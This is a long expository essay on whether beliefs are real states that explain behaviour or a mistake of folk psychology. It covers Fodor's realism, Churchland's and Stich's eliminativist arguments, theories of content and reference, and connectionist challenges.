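# Whether beliefs are real states that explain behaviour or a mistake of everyday psychology

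## What is a belief, and what would it mean for there to be none?

A belief is the attitude of taking something to be true. Everyone has a great many beliefs, most of them mundane, such as that 2 + 2 = 4, that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey, or that a coffee mug is on the desk. When people explain someone's behaviour, they usually cite what that person believed and wanted. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether such explanations are true. Realists hold that beliefs exist, that they are about things in the world, and that they cause behaviour roughly as people ordinarily think they do. Eliminativists hold that there are no beliefs, just as there are no demons, and that a mature science of the mind will not include them. Several other positions accept only part of the everyday view.

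In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside. Anyone could give this explanation without training, and few people would ask for a better one. It explains a visible movement by two states that nobody can see, a desire and a belief. Philosophers use the term "folk psychology" for the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people's behaviour in this way. The explanation needs both states. If Sydney thought the beer was there but had given up drinking, she would stay on the sofa. If she wanted a beer but thought the last one was gone, she might walk to the shop instead.

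The sentence "Sydney thinks that there is beer in the fridge" describes a person's attitude to a proposition. Such states are called propositional attitudes. Another example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), is Ahmed's hope that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life. A proposition is, roughly, what a sentence expresses, so the English "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. People can take different attitudes to the same proposition. For example, Sydney believes that there is beer in the fridge, while her flatmate only hopes there is.

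The proposition is the content of the belief and determines whether the belief is true or false. If the fridge is empty, Sydney's belief is mistaken, whereas her desire for a beer is only unsatisfied. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is supposed to conform to the world, while the world is supposed to conform to a desire.

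### The belief role

Beliefs, hopes and fears can all have the same content, so many philosophers and cognitive scientists distinguish them by what they do. These functionalists hold that a mental state's type depends on what typically causes it and what it typically causes. What the state consists of matters only indirectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief gives the example of a hard drive, which can be plastic or steel and can use magnetic tape or lasers. It counts as a hard drive because of what it does for a computer.

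The role of belief has three parts, and the first is how beliefs are formed. They typically come from evidence. Someone who looks at a red shirt in good light comes to believe that it is red, and Sydney believes that there is beer in the fridge because she saw it there at lunchtime. Beliefs also come from reasoning. A person who believes Q, and that if Q then P, will typically come to believe P when she thinks it over, unless she is already sure that P is false.

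Beliefs guide action. A person who wants an outcome and believes that doing something would bring it about will typically intend to do it, unless a stronger desire conflicts. More generally, a belief makes people act in ways that would satisfy their desires if the belief were true. False beliefs guide action just as true ones do, so Sydney walks to the fridge even if someone has emptied it since lunch.

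The remaining part of a belief's role is its interaction with other mental states. In particular, people take what they believe as given when they reason about other things. If Sydney believes there is beer in the fridge, she relies on that when working out whether she needs to go shopping or whether a watermelon will fit on the shelf. She would not rely in this way on something she merely imagined.

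A belief typically has all of these features, but a state can have some without the others. People with Capgras delusion assert that an impostor has replaced a relative or close friend, yet they may go on living with the "impostor" and make little effort to find the missing person. Some philosophers conclude that the delusion is not a belief, others count it as one, and others place it somewhere in between. Philosophers disagree about how much of the role a state must fill to count as a belief, and this disagreement matters a good deal for eliminativism.

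In everyday English, "I believe that…" sometimes signals that the speaker isn't sure, but it often signals strong, faith-like conviction. The philosophical term implies neither. Perhaps for this reason, scientists often prefer other names for what look like the same states. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, social psychologists write of "attitudes" or "cognitions", and cognitive psychologists of "expectations" or "credences". A psychology textbook that never uses the word "belief" may therefore still rely on the idea of belief.

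### Kinds of belief

Sydney did not spend the whole afternoon thinking about the fridge. From lunchtime until she got thirsty, her belief was a standing belief, one that she had without attending to it. When it came to the front of her mind it became an occurrent belief. On a common picture of memory as a kind of warehouse, a standing belief is a representation in storage and an occurrent belief is the same representation in use. (Many philosophers call standing beliefs "dispositional". The label is unfortunate, because dispositionalism is a theory about what all beliefs are, and someone can accept that there are standing beliefs while rejecting that theory.)

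Anyone who knows that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. A human mind seems unlikely to hold a separate record of each. The usual reply is that most of these beliefs are tacit, meaning that the person has no stored representation with that content but can quickly derive it from one she does have. Quickness is a matter of degree, so there is no sharp line between what someone tacitly believes and what she could work out but does not yet believe. Still, the reply helps realists who think of beliefs as inner representations, because they no longer have to find a stored representation for every belief a person can truly be said to have.

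Confidence also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A standard way to give the number a meaning is through betting. Suppose someone thinks it three times as likely that a restaurant is open as that it is closed. The chances are then 3 in 4 against 1 in 4. A ticket that pays $1 if the restaurant is open, and nothing if it is closed, is worth (0.75 × $1) + (0.25 × $0) = $0.75 to that person. The most that she would pay for the ticket gives her credence, which is 0.75. (On some versions it is the most that she *should* pay.)

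Lotteries make it hard to equate believing something with having a high enough credence in it. Someone with one ticket in a large, fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that her ticket will lose, yet not believe that it will, because she still regards the matter as open. She may also believe that her son is at school, even though her credence in that is well below 0.9999. If she is being reasonable, no single threshold of credence separates what people believe from what they don't, and belief and credence may be separate attitudes. In that case, an argument against the existence of one would not automatically count against the other.

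### What a realist has to defend

The most prominent defender of realism in this debate was the American philosopher Jerry Fodor. According to the summary in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, he held that a mature scientific psychology would posit states that meet two conditions:

1. The states have content. They are about things, and one can ask whether they are true or false.
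2. The states are causes. They figure in genuine causal explanations of behaviour, and in laws.

Sydney's state meets both conditions if it is about the beer in the fridge and if it helped to bring about her walk.

Neither condition mentions belief as such. Fodor thought that our everyday ways of telling beliefs apart might be too "vague and pragmatic" for empirical psychology, and he left the question of which states with content exist to research. He was committed to the view that some such states exist and that they cause people's behaviour.

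Fodor's own list of conditions in *Psychosemantics* (1987) included a third. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991) quote it in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, a critical review of the book. It requires that the generalisations implicit in everyday belief-desire explanation be largely true of the states. This makes realism much harder to establish. If psychologists found inner states that had content and caused behaviour, but combined in such unexpected ways that people seldom did what they thought would get them what they wanted, those states would meet the first two conditions but not the third. Most people in the dispute take realism about belief to include at least a loose version of the third condition, because it would be strange to call a state a belief if it did almost nothing that folk psychology expects of beliefs.

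Jones and colleagues ask why science should bear on whether beliefs exist. Comfortable chairs, Picasso prints and legally binding sales have no place in any respectable science, yet nobody concludes that they don't exist. They answer on Fodor's behalf that people cite beliefs to explain behaviour causally. If such states have no place in any science, those explanations are false, and there is little point in insisting that beliefs exist anyway. They compare the word "phlegmatic", which people still use of one another though they have long since dropped the theory that too much phlegm was responsible.

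This answer may not work. It assumes that a causal explanation can be true only if some science recognises the cause under that description. But a vase can break because a chair fell on it, and that explanation doesn't seem to need a science of chairs. A defender of everyday explanation could likewise say that Sydney's belief explains what she does, even without a science of beliefs, provided that something in her makes up the belief as wood and screws make up the chair.

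### Is folk psychology a theory?

The standard argument for eliminativism starts from an idea that many realists share. In 1956 the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars suggested that people inherit their conception of the mind from their culture, as a primitive theory, rather than getting it by observing the mind's workings directly. Sellars thought the theory was correct, but any theory could in principle be false, so William Ramsey's *Eliminative Materialism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces later eliminativism back to him.

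On this view, folk psychology has generalisations that work much like scientific laws. One is that a person who wants X, and thinks that doing Y is the best way to get it, tends to do Y unless something interferes. The theory also posits beliefs and desires, which nobody observes directly, to explain what people do observe. Children learn it informally as they grow up, and adults find it very useful. Fodor gives the example of a telephone call in which a stranger in Arizona invites him to lecture the following Tuesday, and he answers that he will be on the 3 p.m. flight. Days later and thousands of miles away, the two men meet at the airport. They could predict the meeting from only a few words by using belief-desire psychology.

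If beliefs are the posits of a theory, they could turn out not to exist, like phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning released. Chemists concluded that there was no phlogiston, rather than that it was different from what they had supposed.

Many philosophers deny that folk psychology is a theory. Some think that people understand one another by simulation, which means imagining themselves in the other person's position and seeing what they would do. Ramsey points out that eliminativism is compatible with this view, because it assumes only that people have concepts of mental states and that these concepts assign properties to states which people take to exist. Someone who simulates Sydney still thinks that Sydney believes something, and so takes her to be in a state with a certain content and certain effects. If nothing in Sydney has those properties, that thought is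 false, even though the person reached it by simulation.

### Light and demons

Scientists often discover that people were wrong about something, but they usually still accept that the thing exists. Older theories of light were mistaken or incomplete in many ways, and physicists replaced them without concluding that there is no such thing as light. They identified it with a form of electromagnetic radiation. People also once explained certain kinds of bizarre behaviour by demonic possession. Modern accounts of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome contain nothing that one could sensibly identify with a malevolent spirit, so the change of theory meant accepting that there were no demons. In 1974 the philosopher Steven Savitt called the first kind of change ontologically conservative and the second ontologically radical, where "ontology" means the inventory of what exists. Eliminativists predict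 a radical change for belief.

David Lewis, another American philosopher, had set out a way of thinking about such cases two years earlier. He proposed treating the platitudes of everyday psychology as a description of a set of roles. If some state comes close enough to filling the role of belief, that state is belief. If nothing comes close, there is no such thing. But there is no agreed measure of how close is close enough. People who accept that folk psychology contains some errors, as the old theories of light did, can still disagree about whether the errors are so bad that belief, like demons, does not exist. In much of the dispute, an eliminativist therefore argues that nothing in the brain has some feature that beliefs are supposed to have, and a realist replies that a state never needed that feature to count as a belief in folk psychology.

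A word can fall out of use even though the thing it referred to exists. Doctors no longer diagnose "consumption", but those who did were talking about tuberculosis. Early eliminativists were not always careful about this distinction. In 1965 Richard Rorty seemed to hold both that sensations do not exist and that they are nothing but brain processes. William Lycan and George Pappas argued in 1972 that these claims are incompatible. Either the word "sensation" refers to nothing, which is elimination, or it refers to brain states, which is reduction, an ordinary form of materialism on which sensations exist and are physical.

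If reduction is correct, Sydney's belief about the beer is some state of her brain. Dualists and eliminativists both reject this. Dualists think the belief exists but, like the mind, is non-physical, while eliminativists think there is no such belief.

Eliminativists accept that something in Sydney's brain moves her legs, and they expect neuroscience or some other science to describe it. But they deny that anything there has both the content and the causal powers that folk psychology assigns to her belief. People could still use the word "belief" in everyday conversation, just as people who know that the Earth turns still talk about the sun going down.

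### Kind dissolution

Another possibility is that beliefs exist but make a bad category for science, as weeds do. Weeds exist, but whether a plant counts as one depends largely on who is looking at it, and the category cuts across botanical kinds, so botanists have no use for it. Kind dissolution is dropping a category from science for such reasons without denying that it has members.

Paul Griffiths argued in 1997 that psychologists should drop the category of emotion. Basic fear and anger are evolved, automatic responses to specific conditions. Jealousy and shame are less automatic and depend more on what a person thinks. Griffiths attributes a further group of emotions to social construction. He thinks very different mechanisms almost certainly produce these states, and that a science that lumps them together will go wrong. Edouard Machery made a similar case about concepts. What psychologists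 call a concept may be a prototype (a summary of what typical members of a category are like), a set of exemplars (memories of particular members), or a small theory about the category. Machery thinks psychologists would do better to study each of these under its own name. Neither denies that people get angry or store information about dogs in their heads.

A similar argument about belief might begin with Neil Van Leeuwen's distinction between mundane beliefs, such as that the light switch is to the left, and "groupish" ones, such as that God is a Trinity. Mundane beliefs guide action successfully when they are true, while groupish ones serve to signal group membership, whether or not they are true. If the two differ enough in their causes and effects, perhaps no useful law covers both.

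Any argument for abandoning a scientific category because it is too mixed depends partly on a view about what scientific categories are for, and philosophers of science disagree about that. Critics of Griffiths and Machery reply that memory and inference are also very mixed, and psychologists show no sign of giving those up.

Machery uses the name "scientific eliminativism" for his view that a category can have members but suit science badly. Ramsey (2021), in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn’t*, objects to the name because this view is incompatible with the claim that the category has no members, and so can't be a milder version of it. Ramsey also finds it ironic that philosophers who complain about putting unlike things under one label have put their own view under the label of eliminativism.

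Tümkaya (2026) disputes this correction in *Method Before Ontology*, arguing that eliminativism was from the start a view about method, specifically how to revise, replace or retire the categories of psychology under pressure from science, and that claims about what exists came second. On this reading, kind dissolution clearly belongs to the eliminativist tradition. Tümkaya adds that Rorty and W. V. O. Quine knew of the distinction between elimination and reduction but doubted that it mattered, and that hardly any of the famous eliminativists would count as eliminativists under Ramsey's definition.

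This may well be right as history, but we still need the distinction to ask whether beliefs are real, whatever we call its two sides. If beliefs are like demons, it is false that Sydney went to the fridge because she thought there was beer there. If they are like weeds, that explanation may be true, even though "belief" would not appear in any law of psychology.

The table applies the main positions to Sydney's walk. Representationalism and psychofunctionalism are the usual forms of realism. Dispositionalists identify belief with a pattern of tendencies, and fictionalists treat talk of belief as something like a useful story.

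| Position | Does Sydney believe that there is beer in the fridge? | Why does she walk there? |
|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | Yes. She has an inner representation with that content and uses it in the way characteristic of belief. | The representation, together with her desire, causes the walk. |
| Psychofunctionalism | Yes, if she is in a state with the causal role that empirical psychology discovers for belief. | That state, together with her desire, causes the walk. |
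| Dispositionalism | Yes. She tends to act, think and feel as someone would for whom there is beer in the fridge. | The walk is part of the pattern, whatever inner machinery lies behind it. |
| Fictionalism | Only within the story. | Talk of her belief helps others to predict the walk, but it need not name a real inner state. |
| Kind dissolution | Yes, in the everyday sense. | A real state causes the walk, and scientists should classify it under some narrower heading than "belief". |
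| Eliminativism | No. | Processes in her brain cause the walk, and none of them is a belief. |

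## Why did eliminativists conclude that beliefs do not exist?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, eliminativism about belief grew out of earlier doubts about everyday mental categories. Sellars had proposed that people's conception of the mind is a theory, which could turn out to be false. In 1960 Quine suggested that, since bodily states "exist anyway", science could do without the mental states that supposedly accompany them. Paul Feyerabend went further in 1963, arguing that common sense takes mental states to be non-physical, so if people are wholly physical, nobody has such states. Rorty wrote about sensations, and beliefs became the main target only later.

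### Churchland's argument

Paul Churchland's *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981) makes the best-known case against belief. Churchland begins by arguing that folk psychology has the same structure as a theory in physics. A number completes the phrase "has a mass of n kilograms", just as a proposition completes "believes that p". Physical laws rely on relations between the numbers. For example, a body of mass m accelerates at f/m when a net force f acts on it. The laws of folk psychology rely on relations between the propositions, as when someone who believes that p, and that if p then q, comes to believe that q. Churchland concludes that folk psychology can be true or false in the same way as mechanics.

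Paul Churchland thinks folk psychology, our everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires, is probably false because it explains too little, has hardly improved in 2,500 years, and does not fit with the rest of science. Horgan and Woodward answered each of these charges in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay* (1985).

Churchland lists many things that folk psychology fails to explain, including what sleep is for, how memory finds the right item so quickly, what goes wrong in mental illness, why some people are more intelligent than others, and how a fielder catches a ball on the run. Learning is especially hard for it to explain. Folk psychology treats learning as acquiring and storing beliefs, but infants have to learn how to form and store beliefs, and they can't do this by using beliefs that they are not yet able to form. Fodor's answer was that infants think in an inner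 language from birth. Churchland admits that these failures don't show that folk psychology is false. He thinks they show that it is superficial, and that its falsehood is a real possibility.

Horgan and Woodward reply that nobody can tell in advance which phenomena a single theory should cover. People once expected theories of light to explain facts that we now assign to the physiology and psychology of vision, and this expectation held optics back. Eighteenth-century chemists likewise expected one theory to explain both how metals form compounds and why they are shiny. Folk psychology mainly explains why people act as they do, and sleep or muscular coordination may need a quite different kind of explanation. Horgan and Woodward add that psychologists have developed detailed theories of perception, memory and learning using concepts that closely resemble belief and desire.

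This seems right about most of Churchland's list. An explanation of Sydney's walk to the fridge isn't defective because it doesn't also explain how she keeps her balance on the way. Learning is harder to set aside, because folk psychology does include an account of where beliefs come from. But at most, this shows that some learning doesn't consist in acquiring beliefs, which a realist can accept.

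Churchland argues that folk psychology has stagnated. People once explained the wind's behaviour by its anger and the moon's by its jealousy, but over the last two or three thousand years they have come to apply such explanations literally only to humans and the higher animals. Even for these, he says, we are hardly better at explaining behaviour than Sophocles was.

Horgan and Woodward doubt that folk psychology has changed so little. Europeans in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries probably explained behaviour by character traits more often than people did in the twentieth century, when explanations appealed more to the situation. People have also become more willing to talk about unconscious beliefs and motives. In any case, Horgan and Woodward think progress is the wrong test. Someone who uses folk psychology usually wants to know why a particular person did a particular thing, as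 a detective or a historian does, rather than to discover new laws. Psychologists do look for new laws, and their theories of belief-like states have made surprising predictions that experiments confirmed.

The historical examples are not very strong, because character traits and unconscious motives lie outside the theory's central claim. That claim, that people do what they believe will get them what they want, has barely changed. But a theory can also stay the same because it is roughly right. People no longer use beliefs to explain the wind and the moon, but that is not much evidence against the theory either. If people have beliefs and the wind has none, a theory of belief should fail for the wind and keep working for people.

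Churchland opens the paper with examples of other common-sense theories that failed, such as the ideas that a moving object soon stops if no force acts on it and that the heavens turn daily. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a more general argument. Folk physics, folk biology and folk ideas about disease all proved badly wrong, and the mind is more complex than their subjects, so it would be surprising if people had got the mind right at the first attempt.

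However, much everyday causal thinking has survived. Horgan and Woodward point out that for at least a thousand years people have judged that a rock shattered a pot, that a camel died for lack of water, or that heat makes water boil. These judgements are true, even though they do not belong to a fast-moving theory. An eliminativist can answer that people can see rocks and pots, whereas folk psychology posits beliefs, and that folk theories have been much less reliable about what they posit than about what people can see. So the record of folk theories supports eliminativism only if beliefs are more like crystal spheres than like camels, and that is what the two sides dispute.

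Churchland's main argument is that folk psychology is isolated from natural science. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience fit together into one account of what human beings are and how they move. Belief and desire are not yet part of this account, and Churchland thinks they are unlikely to be reduced to anything in it. He compares folk psychology today to alchemy at the time modern chemistry was taking shape.

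Horgan and Woodward agree that a neat reduction is unlikely, but they deny that anything follows about whether beliefs exist. They appeal to Donald Davidson's view that every particular mental event is a neural event, even though no strict laws connect types of mental event with types of neural event. Similarly, every payment is a physical event, such as handing over coins or sending a signal between two computers, but no law of physics is about payments as such. In the same way, Sydney's belief could be a state of her brain and cause her to walk, even if neuroscientists never find a kind of brain state common to all beliefs about beer.

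So Churchland can't get from "irreducible" to "unreal" without a further argument, and his story about alchemy comes close to supplying one. Alchemists held that metals are shiny and melt when heated because they contain a spirit called mercury. Suppose an alchemist had defended this against the new chemistry by saying that "ensouled by mercury" only means being in some state or other that makes a thing shiny and meltable, and that his theory was safe because chemists would never find a single type of matter behind that state. Churchland aims the story at functionalists, but it also applies to anyone who defends beliefs just by saying that they are irreducible, since the same defence would work for phlogiston or the four humours.

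Realists therefore need a positive reason to think that beliefs exist, and they usually point to everyday success in predicting what people will do. Churchland doesn't deny this success, but he notes that alchemists had some practical success too, which they owed more to the craft they learned as apprentices than to their theory of spirits. The comparison is weakest on this point, because some everyday predictions do seem to come from the theory. Fodor predicted from a short telephone call that a stranger would be at an airport days later, and he seems to have done so by using everyday psychology to work out what the man would now believe and want.

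Churchland also suggested what could replace belief. In one of his scenarios, neuroscientists describe a brain state as a complex "solid" in a space of four or five dimensions, and find the laws by which such solids change and interact. Any sentence that a person sincerely utters is a one-dimensional projection of this solid, like a shadow on a wall. It carries some information about the solid, which is why people who talk about beliefs can predict one another fairly well. But the laws apply to the solids, and nothing in the brain corresponds to the sentence. In a more extravagant scenario, people exchange brain activity directly through implanted transmitters. Churchland estimated that the fibres joining the two halves of a brain can carry at least 200 million bits per second, while spoken English carries fewer than 500.

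He offered these as possibilities and officially concluded only that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination. Lycan observes that nobody has accepted without qualification the claim that no creature has ever had a belief. The Churchlands and others have endorsed it as a plausible conjecture or a good bet.

### Stich and Mrs T

Stephen Stich's *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983) bases its argument on what people do when they say what someone believes. According to the chapter *A Content Theory of Belief*, a speaker who says "Otto believes that snow is white" is comparing Otto with herself. She means, roughly, that Otto is in a belief state with the same content as the one she would normally express by saying "snow is white". This raises the question of what makes two people's states have the same content.

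Stich's most famous example, in the chapter *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, is Mrs T, who worked for his family when he was a child. She had been a young woman with a keen interest in politics when President William McKinley was assassinated in 1901, and she often talked about the assassination in her sixties. In her seventies she began to lose her memory. At first she forgot recent events, then what a president does and who George Washington was. Some weeks before she died, she could still say that McKinley had been assassinated, but when Stich asked whether McKinley was alive or dead, she didn't remember. She couldn't say what an assassination is, what dying is, or whether she herself had died.

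Almost everyone whom Stich asked said that Mrs T no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. Stich supposes that the disease erased her memories but left her reasoning intact. If beliefs are like sentences on a screen in the head, "McKinley was assassinated" was still on her screen after nearly everything else had gone. It had also kept its causal powers. If someone had restored the missing sentences, it would have combined with them as before, and she would have inferred that McKinley was dead. People therefore stopped describing the state as the same belief because so few of her other beliefs were left, even though what it was apt to cause had not changed.

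Milder cases have the same structure. Stich's eight-year-old son and a physicist would both say that E = mc², but we are tempted to deny that they believe the same thing. Or suppose scientists in the distant future have very different ideas about hydrogen from ours, but agree that the Hindenburg exploded because it was full of hydrogen. Most people want to say both that these scientists share our belief and that they don't.

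In *Replies to Critics*, a later essay looking back on the book, Stich says that whether someone counts as believing that p depends on how similar her beliefs are to the speaker's, and on whether they use their words to refer to the same things. Similarity comes in degrees, so descriptions of belief are vague. Which similarities matter also varies with the conversation. We might say at a quiz that the boy believes that E = mc², but not when choosing someone to teach physics. The description also depends on who is giving it, since a speaker whose views were closer to those of the future scientists would find their beliefs easier to describe. Stich argued that a science of what causes behaviour should not classify its states in this way.

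Stich proposed sorting mental states by their syntax instead, meaning the formal features that determine how they interact, regardless of what they are about. A computer can derive "B" from "A" and "if A then B" without any information about what the letters stand for, and Stich thought psychological laws could work the same way. A syntactic psychologist would say that Mrs T kept the same sentence but lost most of the sentences it used to interact with. This explains why she could still repeat it but could no longer draw any conclusions from it, without settling whether she still had the belief.

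Under this proposal, however, psychologists can't mention the content of mental states, so they may miss some regularities in behaviour altogether. People who think that a building is on fire tend to leave it, whether they smelled smoke, heard an alarm or read a message in Finnish. These people all think the same thing, but their inner states may otherwise have little in common.

Even if Stich was right about science, it doesn't follow that there are no beliefs, any more than it follows that there are no chairs. Stich's inner sentences also come from perception, lead to further inner sentences and guide action, so they do much of what beliefs are supposed to do. His account seems to show only that beliefs don't form a single scientific kind, or perhaps even to partly vindicate folk psychology. In 1983, Stich himself left open whether the words of folk psychology refer to anything.

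The evidence is also open to some doubt. Stich now worries that he relied on his own intuitions and those of a few colleagues and graduate students, who may not be typical of people in general. He had held that the everyday concept of belief is "broad", meaning that what someone believes depends partly on things outside her head. Hewson tested this experimentally and found that people favour a "narrow" concept instead. Her finding counts against what Stich said about reference more than against the case of Mrs T, where everything that changed was in her head.

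Stich later gave up the conclusion that content has no role in scientific psychology. He had assumed that all serious psychology would gradually become computational, and it did not. Psychologists who study biases in judgement, or how children come to understand other minds, regularly refer to beliefs and desires, and their fields are flourishing. He finds this puzzling because he still suspects that everyday descriptions of belief are vague and depend on context. He likes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that scientists often use simplified models without settling exactly how the models resemble the real thing. If this does no harm in physics or biology, it may also be harmless in psychology.

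### Is there such a thing as content?

A more radical argument is that no state of the brain has content at all, in which case none of them is a belief.

Alexander Rosenberg, the best-known defender of this view, argues that nothing in the brain is about anything. Suppose a group of neurons is about Paris. The neurons don't look like Paris, as a photograph might. They are not a conventional sign either, like a red light that means "stop" because drivers treat it that way, since nobody inside the head reads them. If a second group of neurons interprets the first as being about Paris, the second group must itself be about Paris, and the same problem arises for it.

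Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin raise what they call the "hard problem of content". They accept that inner states vary reliably with things in the world, but deny that this is enough for content. A tree's rings vary with its age, but they are not a claim about its age that could be mistaken. Hutto and Myin are mostly sceptical about content in basic cognition, such as perceiving and moving about, so their argument doesn't immediately apply to what Sydney thinks about her fridge.

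The usual reply is that content can be naturalised, meaning that we can explain it in terms of relations that natural science already accepts. Such theories have to allow for error. For example, frogs snap at passing flies, and also at small dark pellets. If the state that triggers the snap is about flies, it is mistaken when a pellet sets it off. If it is about flies or pellets, the frog never makes a mistake. There are several kinds of theory:

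- On informational theories, a state is about whatever it reliably carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. Fred Dretske developed a theory of this kind. The difficulty is that the frog's state carries information about pellets as well.
- Causal theories say that a state is about what causes it, if it does so in the right way. Fodor proposed that the mistaken causes depend on the correct ones. A cow on a dark night can make someone think "horse", but only because horses make people think "horse", and the dependence doesn't run the other way.
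- On structural theories, a set of inner states represents a domain because the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things in it, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground.
- On teleological theories, content depends on biological function. The frog's state is about flies, or frog food, if natural selection favoured the mechanism because it got frogs fed. A pellet then causes an error, just as a heart can fail to pump. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander defend versions of this.

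None of these theories is generally accepted, but each answers Rosenberg's regress by holding that neurons can be about Paris because of how they relate to Paris, without anything in the head to interpret them. The sceptic has to show that no such relation is enough, and disagreement among philosophers doesn't show that.

Even a complete failure to naturalise content might not lead to eliminativism. By 1996, Stich held that it would not do so on any plausible account of naturalising, according to the bookseller Powell's description of his *Deconstructing the Mind*. If "naturalising" means defining something strictly in physical terms, nobody has done that for chairs or elections either. If it means something weaker, the sceptic has to explain why content fails the test and why anything that fails it is unreal.

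### Does eliminativism refute itself?

Many philosophers have thought that eliminativism can't be true, or at least that nobody can coherently assert it. They argue that a person who asserts something expresses a belief, so an eliminativist who asserts that there are no beliefs expresses one and is therefore wrong. C. D. Broad made a version of this objection in 1925.

The statement "there are no beliefs" doesn't contradict itself, since it was presumably true before there were any animals. The objection that eliminativism refutes itself must therefore be about the act of asserting that statement, and it relies on the principle that every genuine assertion expresses a belief. Eliminativists reject this principle. They accept that people make assertions, but think folk psychology is wrong about what produces them.

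Churchland illustrates the reply with a parody he takes from Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, many people thought that living things differ from dead ones because they contain a vital spirit. Suppose someone denied that this spirit exists. A critic could answer that if this were true, the speaker would be dead and his words would be meaningless noise. The critic obviously assumes the theory that the speaker rejects.

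The parody succeeds against the simple form of the objection. But biologists now have a detailed account of how things live without vital spirit, and eliminativists have no comparable account of how people make assertions without beliefs. They still need to explain how asserting something differs from lying or reciting a line in a play, if not in what the speaker believes.

Paul Boghossian has a stronger version of this objection, aimed at those who deny that thoughts have content. He argues that if their arguments work for thoughts, they work equally well for sentences, so no sentence is true or false, including "folk psychology is false". Michael Devitt and Georges Rey reply that this assumes a sentence's meaning has to do with the conditions under which it is true, which an eliminativist can also reject. She would then need another theory of meaning. They think the size of this task makes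 eliminativism implausible but not incoherent.

How serious the problem is depends on what the eliminativist denies. Someone who thinks brains contain representations, but none with the causal role of belief, can say her own words are meaningful and true. Rosenberg's position is much more awkward. Churchland is somewhere in between. One of his scenarios includes a future language whose strings are neither true nor false, but he argues for that possibility in English sentences that he presumably wants us to accept as true.

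### The argument from reference

Stich eventually decided that arguments for eliminativism, including his own, had a gap in them. Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, set out the usual reasoning in steps:

1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory, and "belief" is one of its theoretical terms.
2. Folk psychology is radically false.
3. A theoretical term refers to whatever has most of the properties that the theory describes. The central terms of a radically false theory therefore refer to nothing.
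4. So "belief" refers to nothing.
5. Something is a belief if and only if the word "belief" refers to it.
6. So there are no beliefs.

The first two steps are controversial. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, argue that the term "folk psychology" is itself ambiguous, since it can mean a theory stored in people's heads or one implicit in the way they talk. Even if both steps are correct, the conclusion still depends on the theory of reference in step 3, and there are alternatives to that theory.

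Lycan accepts that folk psychology is a theory and may be badly wrong, but he rejects the eliminativists' conclusion. He favours a causal-historical theory of reference, on which a word refers to whatever its first users were in contact with, and later speakers inherit that reference. People who thought whales were fish were still talking about whales. Similarly, Lycan expects "belief" to turn out to refer to some inner state that carries information, even if that state has only a few of the properties people ascribe to beliefs. If he is right, beliefs exist, and we were mistaken about what they are like.

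Bishop and Stich think that finding the correct theory of reference wouldn't help unless someone also defended step 5, which both sides use without argument. The step looks trivial, and any relation that deserves the name "reference" must satisfy it. But the eliminativist says that reference is a matter of fitting a description, while Lycan says it is a matter of causal history. These relations connect the same word to different things, so they can't both satisfy step 5, and perhaps neither does. As far as Bishop and Stich know, nobody has tried to show that either does.

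Stich also asks what would make a theory of reference correct. Philosophers usually test such theories against intuitions about odd cases, which suggests that they are trying to describe a theory of reference that people hold but can't state. A perfect description of that theory would be interesting psychology, but it might not tell us what exists. Alternatively, a science might discover what reference is, as physics did for energy. No science has done so yet, and linguistics, anthropology and the history of science may each need a different reference relation. Stich concludes that, either way, eliminativists can't infer that beliefs don't exist from the claim that everyday psychology is false. His argument is an equal problem for realists who rely on reference, as Lycan does.

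The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that this argument would also count against distinctions philosophers still use, since they have conflicting intuitions about what counts as a cause or a person too. Eliminativists also don't need a complete theory of reference. They only need to show that people can use a word for something that turns out not to exist, as they did with "demon" and "black bile".

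This reply works for demons, because nothing is remotely like one, so no one needs a theory of reference to know that they don't exist. But if the brain turns out to contain states that resemble beliefs in some ways and not in others, we do seem to need such a theory, or at least a decision about how to use the word "belief". To avoid Stich's difficulty, an eliminativist would have to show that nothing in the head is even close to a belief. In 1990, Ramsey, Stich and Joseph Garon argued that certain neural networks might be a model of such a head.

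## Do neural networks store anything that could count as a single belief?

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), Ramsey, Stich and Garon described a kind of neural network that stores information about many propositions without a separate part for any of them. They argued that if human memory works the same way, people have no beliefs.

### Propositional modularity

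The argument starts from what Ramsey and colleagues call "propositional modularity". They say folk psychology takes a belief to have content, to be functionally discrete, and to help cause behaviour and other beliefs. A state is functionally discrete if a person can gain or lose it, and it can be active or idle, independently of her other states.

Folk psychology allows that Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but nothing else. This is slightly too strong because, as Egan (1995) points out in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something and that nobody can ring him. Beliefs may therefore come and go in small clusters, but Egan accepts that folk psychology is committed to something like propositional modularity.

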